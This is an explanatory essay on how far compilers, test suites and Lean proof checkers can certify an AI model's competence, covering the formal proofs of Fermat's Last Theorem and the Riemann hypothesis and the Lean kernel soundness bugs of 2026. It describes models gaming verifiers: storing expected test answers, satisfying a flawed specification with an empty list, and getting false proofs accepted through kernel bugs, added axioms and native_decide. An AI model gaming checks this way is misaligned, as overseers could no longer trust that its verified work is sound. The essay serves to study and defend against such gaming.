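# What compilers, test suites and proof checkers can and cannot certify about an AI model's competence

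## What a compiler, a test suite and a proof checker each establish

A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a piece of work by a fixed procedure. Compilers, test suites and proof checkers are the verifiers people most often run on the output of AI models, which now write much of the world's new software and a growing number of mathematical proofs. They are appealing because they can check a program or formal proof without relying on anyone's impression of it, whereas a model's essay or diagnosis needs a reader who can judge it. Their verdict is the same however fluent the model's accompanying explanation is.

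The volume of AI-written work makes this appeal stronger. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by Leonardo de Moura, the creator of the proof assistant Lean, describes a 100,000-line C compiler written by AI agents at Anthropic. Working in parallel, the agents finished it in two weeks for less than $20,000, and it can compile the Linux operating system and several widely used database programs. Few people will read those lines closely, so most of the confidence in such a program has to come from running other programs on it.

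An artefact is the program, patch (a change to an existing program) or formal proof being checked. The verifier compares it with a specification, a written statement, in tests or in logic, of what the artefact must do. Intent is what the people who asked for the work wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. A false accept occurs when the verifier passes an artefact that does not do what they intended, and a false reject occurs when it fails one that does. A verifier can make either error even when it works correctly, because it checks the artefact only against the specification, which may not match the intent.

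Sorting shows how this happens. The intent is easy to state: take a list of whole numbers and return the same numbers in ascending order. *Djinnlang* (2026), which presents a programming language built around specifications, calls sorting the canonical example for such languages.

### The compiler's type check

A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can run and checks the code against the rules of the language. In many languages, the most informative of these checks is the type check. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list of whole numbers, and the type check confirms that every operation receives values of a kind it can handle. If a program tries to multiply a number by a piece of text, the compiler rejects it before it runs.

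Milner's classic theorem, in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978), is that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". As *Revisiting "well-typed programs cannot go wrong"* (2017) explains, "wrong" is a special value in Milner's mathematical model that signifies a type error at run time. The theorem therefore rules out type errors on every input, but no other kind of error.

The sorting function has the type "list of whole numbers in, list of whole numbers out". Functions that return their input unchanged, reverse it, or always return the empty list have the same type, so they all compile.

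A compiler's rejection is more informative than its acceptance, because a program that does not compile cannot run. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) restricts a model to well-typed code as it writes, which cut compilation errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. More of the programs also worked, but the researchers had to run separate tests to establish that. Type checkers can wrongly reject some programs. Most compilers refuse ill-typed code even when it is harmless because no input can ever reach it.

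### The test suite

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A program passes a test suite if it passes every test in it. A suite for judging a patch usually has two parts. The first contains tests for the reported fault, which fail on the old code and must pass on the patched code. The second contains regression tests, which passed before the patch and must still pass, to check that the patch has not broken other functions. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software repairs, judges patches this way.

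Suppose the sorting function is checked with five tests, each pairing a short unsorted list with its sorted version. A function can pass all five by storing the answers in a table and returning any other list unchanged. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had models write programs together with machine-checkable proofs of their correctness. Some tasks came with tests, which the researchers hid from the models, reasoning that a model could otherwise easily design a program that passes them all.

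Even when the author is honest, tests cover only a small fraction of the cases a program may have to handle. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Larger programs are also more likely to contain a fault. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about p^N, so a program with a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, more likely than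 not contains a fault.

The remark is too strong if taken literally. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an online commentary, points out that testing every possible input proves correctness when the set of inputs is finite, and that tests always prove the absence of bugs on the inputs they tried. Dijkstra's multiplier has a finite set of inputs, but still too many to test. A sorting function has to handle lists of any length, so it can't be tested exhaustively.

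### The proof checker

Dijkstra concluded in *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, that a demonstration of correctness should depend only on the text of the program. A proof checker makes such a demonstration mechanical. It takes a theorem and a proof, both in a formal language, and confirms that each step of the proof follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. How the author found the proof makes no difference. In Lean, an open-source programming language and proof assistant, a small core called the kernel does this checking. The online guide *What is the kernel?* justifies keeping the kernel small on the grounds that a reader can ignore any bugs in the search for a proof and rely on the kernel alone.

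When the artefact is a program, the theorem is a claim about its behaviour on all inputs. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the textbook Software Foundations, works through the standard example. Insertion sort sorts everything after a list's first item, then inserts that item where it belongs. The proof first shows that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list ordered. So if the function orders every list of a given length, it also orders every list one item longer. Since the empty list counts as ordered, it follows by induction that the function orders lists of every length. This proof takes only a few lines and covers infinitely many inputs, which no test suite can do.

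What those lines establish depends on the theorem. Suppose the specification demands only that the output be in order. A function that always returns the empty list then meets it, and the proof takes a single step. The checker is right to accept this proof, since the theorem is true. The textbook's specification avoids the trap with a second demand, that the output be a permutation (a rearrangement) of the input. For a function f the full requirement is:

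*for every list L, f(L) is in order, and f(L) is a rearrangement of L.*

The empty-list function now fails on every non-empty list. For whole numbers, the two requirements together fully determine the output, because a given collection of numbers has only one ascending order. If the list contains people sorted by age, the requirements allow two people of the same age to appear in either order. Someone who wanted to keep tied people in their original order would have to add that to the specification.

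A real specification had this flaw. One of the Lean tasks that Bursuc and colleagues used asked for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Its membership clause required a number to be in the result exactly when it was in the input and occurred once in the result. An empty result satisfies this clause, because no number is in it and no number occurs in it once, so both sides of the "exactly when" are false for every number. A model returned the empty list with a short proof, and Lean accepted it. A comment in the same file gave a sample input with its expected output, and running that example would have exposed the fault. When the researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

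No proof can fully establish that a specification is right. The textbook quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." Its partial remedy is to write the specification in two different ways and prove them equivalent. For example, proving that "each item is no larger than the next" is equivalent to "each item is no larger than any later one" makes a mistake in either less likely. But such a proof can't reveal a requirement that both versions omit, such as speed. A function that tries every rearrangement of its input until it finds one in order satisfies the full specification above. On twenty different numbers, it may have to try more than two quintillion rearrangements, which would take 77 years at a billion per second.

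The table gives the best verdict each function can obtain, supposing that the five test lists are short and out of order.

| Function | Type check | Five tests | Proof that the output is in order | Proof that it is in order and a rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input unchanged | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| Stores the five answers | accept | accept | reject | reject |
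| Always returns the empty list | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Tries every rearrangement | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Insertion sort | accept | accept | accept | accept |

Proof checkers also often reject programs that work. A correct sorting function fails if its proof has a gap. Bursuc and colleagues found that at least one of the models they tried succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, but on only 27% of those in Lean. The models wrote programs easily and had more trouble with the proofs, so the Lean figure is a poor guide to how many of the programs were wrong.

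### Capability, competence and disposition

These verdicts all concern artefacts, but people usually want to know about the model, and they may be asking about any of three properties. Capability is what a model can do at least sometimes, under favourable conditions. Competence is dependable ability across a whole class of tasks, including untested ones. Disposition, which much of the recent literature calls propensity, is what a model tends to do when it has several options. A model that works out one correct sorting function has shown a capability. Competence at sorting would mean writing correct functions for other kinds of data, in other languages and from badly worded requests. A model that could write the function, but stores the expected answers instead whenever it can see the tests, has the capability and a disposition that makes it hard to rely on.

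The word "competence" is used in different ways. In cognitive science, and in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), it means having an ability, while "performance" means displaying that ability on a given occasion. The distinction is useful whatever terms are used, because a single success or failure is weak evidence of whether the ability is present. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a child who fails a psychological test because she does not understand how the question is worded. Models likewise fail because of how a prompt is formatted.

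Researchers have been measuring AI models' capabilities for longer than their dispositions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes the lag to the lack of a proper formal model, and supplies one. In the standard formal model of capability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success rises with the AI model's ability relative to that difficulty. With dispositions, an AI model can be too cautious or too bold, so each task has a lower and an upper bound, and success is most likely when the AI model's tendency lies between them. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses this approach to build test items. A compiler or a proof checker has no such scale. It accepts or rejects the artefact, and the result does not show the choices the AI model made while producing it.

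### From "accepted" to "competent"

The inference from "the verifier accepted it" to "the model is competent" needs five premises.

1. **The checker is sound.** Whatever it accepts does meet the specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, which concerns an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, lists among its assumptions that the prover checked the proof correctly, and judges this unlikely to be false. The risk depends partly on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest attempts from malicious ones that may exploit bugs in the system, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

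2. **The specification matches the intent.** The empty-list function gets through where this premise fails. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, stress that Lean's kernel certifies a proof of the formal statement and has no bearing on whether that statement encodes the problem someone had in mind.

3. **The checks cover the inputs that matter.** Five lists do not. A proof covers every input that its theorem mentions, though a theorem that begins "for every list without repeated items" leaves the other lists unchecked.

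4. **The pass was earned.** The model did the task, and did not get the verifier's approval by some other route, such as a table of stored answers or an edit to the specification.

5. **The result generalises to the model.** What held for this artefact holds for the others that the model would produce across the same class of tasks.

The premises about soundness, matching intent and coverage together support a conclusion about the artefact, which is enough for some purposes. Someone who needs one sorting function, and has a proof of the right theorem about it, can use it without judging the model that wrote it. A claim about the model also needs the premises about earning and generalising, which neither a kernel nor a compiler tests. Dijkstra's arithmetic applies to the whole chain, so someone who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about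 59% sure that they all hold.

Safety is a further claim, and it does not follow even when the other five are true. In most programming languages, a function can sort a list correctly and also send a copy of it to a stranger, and a proof about the returned list does not cover the copy. Similarly, a model can be dependably skilled at writing correct programs and still be disposed to use that skill for ends its users would reject, and greater skill makes such a disposition more dangerous.

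## When a verifier's verdict is strong evidence of capability

Some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. For example, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is the product of two primes, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Someone trying one prime after another would fail more than ten million times before reaching the smaller factor, but checking the pair takes a single multiplication. The checker does not need to trust the finder, because the result is the same wherever the factors came from. A correct answer is also evidence about the finder, who is very unlikely to have guessed those two numbers.

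Proofs have the same asymmetry, though checking them can still take human readers a lot of work. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Pierre de Fermat wrote down around 1637, is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. According to Anthropic, a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 wrong proofs in its first year. After Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians checked it for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which took Wiles about a year to close.

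A formal proof shifts work from the reader to the writer, who must spell out every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Once a formal proof is written, checking it takes only computer time. AI models can now do much of the writing, so people can use proof checkers to judge them on problems of this size.

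Acceptance is strong evidence that a model has a capability only if a model without it would be very unlikely to pass. This requires four conditions:

- People fix the statement before the model starts, and it is short enough for them to read. Otherwise the model may prove something easier.
- The answer is too improbable to guess. A guesser is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, and once in a thousand on a question whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, but nobody writes a thousand-line proof by luck.
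- No copy of the answer is within the model's reach, in its training data or online.
- The checker rarely accepts a wrong answer.

When all four hold, one acceptance is enough, because a capability is something a model can do at least sometimes.

### The arithmetic of an acceptance

Bayes' theorem measures how strong the evidence is. Let p be the share of submitted proofs that are right, a the chance that the verifier accepts a right proof, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The probability that an accepted proof is right is:

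*pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)*

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 submitted proofs are correct. A proof checker that accepts every correct proof and one in 10,000 incorrect ones will accept the 100 correct proofs and, on average, about one incorrect proof, so a proof it accepts has about a 99% chance of being correct. A human judge who accepts every correct proof but also 30% of the incorrect ones will accept the same 100 along with 2,970 incorrect proofs, so a proof the judge accepts has only about a 3% chance of being correct.

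The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. The row for one in 622 represents the 1908 prize if one correct proof had arrived with the 621 wrong ones.

| Share of submissions that are right | Probability of being right if the checker accepts | Probability of being right if the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 3% |
| 1 in 622 | 94% | 0.5% |
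| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.03% |

Nearly all the difference between the columns comes from f. The value of a matters little, since a checker that rejected half of the right proofs would lower the table's 99% only to 98%. The rate of one in 10,000 is illustrative and nobody has measured it, and it has to cover every way a wrong answer can pass. If one wrong submission in a hundred passes because the formal statement does not mean what its readers think, the 99% falls to about 50%, however good the kernel is. The calculation also treats wrong proofs as honest mistakes. A model that searched for wrong proofs that the checker accepts could make f much higher.

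The same formula applies to the model's ability if p is the prior probability that the model can solve the problem and f is the chance that it would pass even if it could not. That chance is at most the sum of the chances that the statement is easier than intended, that the model guesses, that it copies, and that the checker errs. The largest of these matters most. With a prior of 1% and a 5% chance that the solution was in the training data, acceptance raises the probability that the model can solve the problem to only about 17%, and a better checker would hardly change that.

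Adding judges might remedy the problem in the right-hand column. If eight judges erred independently and all had to agree, they would accept fewer than one in 10,000 wrong proofs. But real judges are unlikely to err independently, since a fluent passage that misleads one may well mislead the rest.

The judge's 30% and the checker's one in 10,000 are both invented, but impressions of AI's work can be badly wrong. In the first half of 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with sixteen experienced open-source developers. They worked through 246 real tasks on their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. With the tools they took 19% longer, according to the abstract quoted by Willison (2025) in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Although they knew the code well, they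 thought afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but a growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR considers the resulting data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. It nevertheless concluded in its February 2026 progress report that recent models speed developers up materially. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" on the size of the change, in a passage quoted by birchtree.me's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. The gap between felt and measured speed in the first trial is still a reason to be wary of impressions, but it concerns speed and gives no estimate of how often a wrong proof fools a reader.

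### Formalising a known proof

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its Claude agents had written about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the finished proof uses 29,511 theorems, and people wrote none of the mathematics or the Lean during the run except the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement.

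Most of the conditions for strong evidence hold here. The goal fits on one line, and a program called comparator confirmed that it matches Mathlib's own statement of the theorem. The proof contains 29,511 theorems, too many to have been guessed. Lean and a separately written checker both accepted it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and ran comparator himself. He wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, on a machine with 96 processor cores.

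The condition about copies holds only in part. The agents followed a published 1995 account of Wiles's argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two earlier formalisation projects, one of them Buzzard's. But they had no complete Lean proof to copy, so the result is strong evidence that the system could turn a very long argument into formal steps and fill in what the literature leaves out, though not that it could have discovered the argument.

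Buzzard makes a similar distinction. He was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right, so p in the formula could barely rise, and he says that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the formalisation. The prior probability that an AI system could formalise the proof in 11 days was much lower. For his own five-year, £1 million project, Buzzard had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s, alongside other work that the Anthropic run did not attempt.

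The capability also depended on the set-up. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Later attempts succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which, so that agents can work in parallel and choose what to prove next. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before others tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. The whole run used about six billion output tokens, the word fragments in which models write. If Anthropic had stopped after the first attempts, their failure would have been weak evidence of what the model could do with better tools.

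### Proving something new

A model is unlikely to have copied its solution to an open problem, since nobody has published one. Its success is also less expected beforehand, because human experts have usually tried and failed. Lean's formalisation leaderboard gives preference to problems that already have a public informal solution. A benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead gives models 68 open problems, with a default budget of $300 for each. Epoch AI requires formal proofs, which it notes makes the task harder, because a model might find the right argument but be unable to formalise it.

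OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published around the start of August 2026, presents ten results from an internal version of a model called Astra. Each result settled a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean.

One of Astra's results concerned how fast two players' chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once shrinks as the number of copies grows. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on this question for years and in 2016 had proved a polynomial rate, which is comparatively slow. Astra proved an exponential one. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, includes Yuen's reaction. He presumed that the proof was correct, citing the Lean formalisation, but said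 that he did not yet understand it. Without a formal proof, he would have had to work through the argument before he had much reason to believe it.

Accounts of the cost differ. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post that shares OpenAI's title, says OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each problem. OpenAI's page gives roughly $2,000 as the price of all the tokens used in solving "these problems", which is a total for all ten, or about $200 each on average. It covers finding the solutions but not the other major problems that OpenAI tried and failed to solve.

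Within a day of the announcement, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reported that Claude Fable, a model already on the market, had solved five of the ten. He said he used a generic prompt, gave the model no internet access, and took care that no information leaked. He did know the problems were solvable, which is valuable when choosing where to spend effort. Still, if the five solutions are right, Fable could have solved these problems before anyone asked it to. Although a verified success can establish a capability, a model may lack such a success only because nobody has tried to get one.

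OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given to an internal model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke the argument of one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

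Buzzard noted in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones did not. This is weak statistical evidence for Lean, because the three papers shared a single error, and an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would occur in one without Lean code about 55% of the time. A better argument is that Lean's kernel checks every step, and a step with the wrong sign will normally not follow from the steps before it. Buzzard also cautioned that nobody had yet run all the necessary tests on many of the manuscripts with Lean code, some of which does not even state the paper's main theorem.

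The Riemann hypothesis was a harder test because any claimed proof of it was so unlikely to be correct. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. It limits how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, which consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

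No referee could have read the whole Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but its correctness was settled within a day. The hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that two independent tools had matched Alpöge's theorem to that statement. It also reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and that several checkers had accepted the proof, including two with formal proofs of their own soundness. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check that compiled all 175,187 files and found no errors.

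The extra checkers matter when the prior is this low. If one claimed proof in 10,000 is right, a proof accepted by a checker that errs once in 10,000 times has only a 50% chance of being right, as in the last row of the table. Acceptance by a second checker with the same error rate, and errors independent of the first's, would raise that to 99.99%.

On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a conventional proof of the same hypothesis, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Those readers had to engage with the argument to judge it, whereas Alpöge's proof passed verification before outsiders understood it. Understanding it is taking longer, and Rubinstein's working guide, already 265 pages long, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

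Claude's share of this capability is harder to determine. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts. The verdict is therefore strong evidence of what an expert number theorist and the model could do together. Lean would have accepted the same 17 million lines if Alpöge had supplied every idea or none, so dividing the credit requires records of how they worked.

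## When the checker itself is wrong

Proof checkers, like other programs, have bugs. How often Lean accepts a wrong proof depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for its result to be right. The trusted base includes the kernel, the compiler that translated the kernel's source code into machine code, the runtime library the kernel uses, the operating system and the hardware.

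The rules of Lean's logic must also be consistent, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Nobody can prove their consistency without assuming something at least as strong, but logicians can compare them with set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's rules are consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent with an added axiom that supplies infinitely many very large sets. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) sharpened this result in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* by proving that a formula about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in one system exactly when it has a proof in the other. The bugs described below were all in code, not in the logic.

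### Why the kernel is small

Because Lean has a small kernel, readers don't have to trust the rest of its code, most of which helps people and models write proofs. That code outputs a proof term, a complete record of the proof in a small core language, and the kernel checks the term from scratch.

Lean can also export the term as a file, which anyone can recheck with a different program. The main one is nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The hope is that a bug in one checker will be absent from the other. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this arrangement worked well for many years, with very few serious bugs. He says this changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs.

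### The Collatz "disproof"

The first of two kernel bugs that July was comparatively harmless. Patrick Hulin found it with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. A malicious metaprogram (a program that runs inside Lean and builds definitions or proofs) could use the bug to get a proof of any statement accepted. But according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already subvert proof checking more directly.

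Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof left no gaps, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the kernel's acceptance of the invalid proof to how it handled nested inductive types. An inductive type defines a kind of data by listing the ways to build it. A list of numbers, for example, is either empty or a number followed by another list. A definition is nested when the new type appears inside an existing one, as when a family tree consists of a person and a list of family trees. To process such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type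 to stand in for the inner one. Some types take a parameter that their contents never mention. Such a parameter was missing from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked it. A proof's author could put an ill-typed expression there and use it to derive a contradiction.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's repository to a small proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Since False implies every statement, his proof could be used to "prove" any theorem. The developers had a fix within an hour of his report and released it the same day in version 4.32.2. In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) later demonstrated the flaw with a proof that 0 = 1. The proof passed with full kernel checking switched on, and Lean listed no axioms behind it, so an auditor relying on those two signs would have seen nothing wrong.

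Someone writing ordinary Lean could not have hit this bug by accident, because Lean's front end checks the expression that the kernel skipped. Exploiting it took a metaprogram that sent the definition straight to the kernel, so some people proposed restricting metaprograms. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker can also bypass the front end by writing Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

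Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may be malicious, did not stop the exploit either. A trusted person writes the theorem's statement in one file, and the prover supplies the proof in another. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the computer, and exports the results. It then checks that the statement means the same in both files and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and passes the exported proof to the kernel. This stops a prover who redefines a term, adds an axiom or interferes with the kernel's process. The July exploit needed none of these tricks. The bad definition could survive the export, and the kernel made the same mistake as before. Lean's *Comparator* lists the kernel's correctness among its assumptions. If the user enables nanoda, only one of the two kernels has to be correct, but the sample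 configuration leaves it off.

Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but because of an unrelated bug, it did not verify the type name in a projection (an expression that extracts one field from a structured piece of data). Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, but the copy of nanoda that checked the Collatz proof was a week old and still had the bug, so it accepted the expression that Lean's kernel had skipped. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

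De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the exploit needed two distinct bugs in two programs, but that users who rely on it need current versions of both. That is fair, but the incident weakens the case for multiplying two checkers' error rates. Multiplying them is reasonable for honest mistakes, which trigger a bug only by chance, but an author who is trying to get an invalid proof accepted can choose one that exploits a bug in each checker. The risk then depends on whether both checkers have an exploitable bug at the same time, and on how quickly users install the fixes.

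Lawrence Paulson, the creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, took a harsher view in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), writing that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, describes some such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped the developers search Lean's kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. They found several more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them.

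Paulson's other criticism is stronger. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in. Isabelle and its relatives instead construct them outside the kernel, by proof from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. This takes much more work, which Paulson, borrowing from Bertrand Russell, calls "honest toil". Lean's mistake was in its kernel's code for nested types, which a smaller kernel would not have had.

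### Ways past a correct kernel

A false proof can also get through when the kernel works perfectly. The simplest way is to declare the desired conclusion as an axiom and then cite it as the proof. The kernel correctly accepts this, since the conclusion does follow from the axiom. Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem, and most ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones, so an extra axiom is easy to spot.

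The command "native_decide" adds an axiom of its own. It settles a question by compiling a program, running it and taking the answer as true. This is much faster than having the kernel do the computation, but it adds the whole compiler to the trusted base. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that bugs in the compiled code have already allowed proofs of False, and they recommend that benchmarks forbid the command or restrict it carefully.

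The security firm Trail of Bits found an example while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. The firm's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts a slice of text. When a program requested a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave the empty text, but the compiled version returned the entire original. Lean's ordinary evaluator could therefore prove that the slice was empty, and "native_decide" could prove that it was not. The researchers derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and the printed list of axioms included the one that "native_decide" had added.

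Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe a loophole that affected published results. Lean's "apply?" command searches for a theorem that fits the current goal. In versions before 4.20.0, it could report success without the usual warning about an incomplete proof, even though no finished theorem had gone through the kernel's normal check. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this. The problems came from two widely used benchmarks, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench.

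| Weakness | How a bad proof passes | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Added axiom | It assumes what it should prove | The list of axioms |
| "native_decide" | It uses an error in compiled code | The list of axioms |
| "apply?" bug | It skips the kernel's normal check | Lean 4.20.0 or later |
| Kernel bug of 22 July | A metaprogram exploits it from inside the kernel's process | Comparator |
| Kernel bug of 28 July | The kernel accepts an ill-typed definition | Lean 4.32.2 or later, or a current version of nanoda |
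| Wrong statement | The proof is valid, but of something else | A careful reader |

The stronger checks take more effort. The Lean Language Reference reserves its "gold standard", which is running comparator with external checkers enabled, for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes and unaligned AI.

### More checkers, and a checker with a proof

After July the developers made nanoda the default on comparator's public website and encouraged people to write more kernels. In February, Breitner had announced on the Lean community's Zulip chat that the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests and compares checkers, had five separate checkers (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). By late November it had 36 entries, including kernels in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The site runs each entry on valid proofs and on 97 invalid ones. Lean's official kernel rejects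 all 97, while several of the newer checkers still accept at least one.

Counting checkers overstates the protection, because some share their design or code. Lean4lean, by Mario Carneiro, is a port of the official kernel to Lean, and it had the same nested-type bug. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation". The Arena's 97 invalid proofs are also a test suite, so Dijkstra's remark applies to them. They can show that a checker has a known kind of bug but cannot rule out an unknown one.

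Ruling out unknown bugs requires a proof about the checker. Carneiro has been working on one for lean4lean for several years, and *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports that the work has already exposed one soundness bug. But in July his consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura expects that finishing that part would have revealed the nested-type bug.

Breitner looked for a quicker route and on 30 July asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic based on sets. Its result on a given proof would then be reliable even if nobody had verified the whole checker. After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he gave it up.

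His next checker, con-leche, has a proof that covers every input. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under his close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, they have a model in set theory, an interpretation that makes all of them true. No interpretation makes False true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it, provided that set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. In November it accepted the exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis in just over three minutes on 64 threads, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

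This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's own proof. A kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but only if the proof's error was one that the bug made the kernel miss. Anyone can recheck the proof with a kernel that shares no code with Lean's. The proof also covers only con-leche's source code, not the compiled version that computers run.

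### How far to trust a compiler

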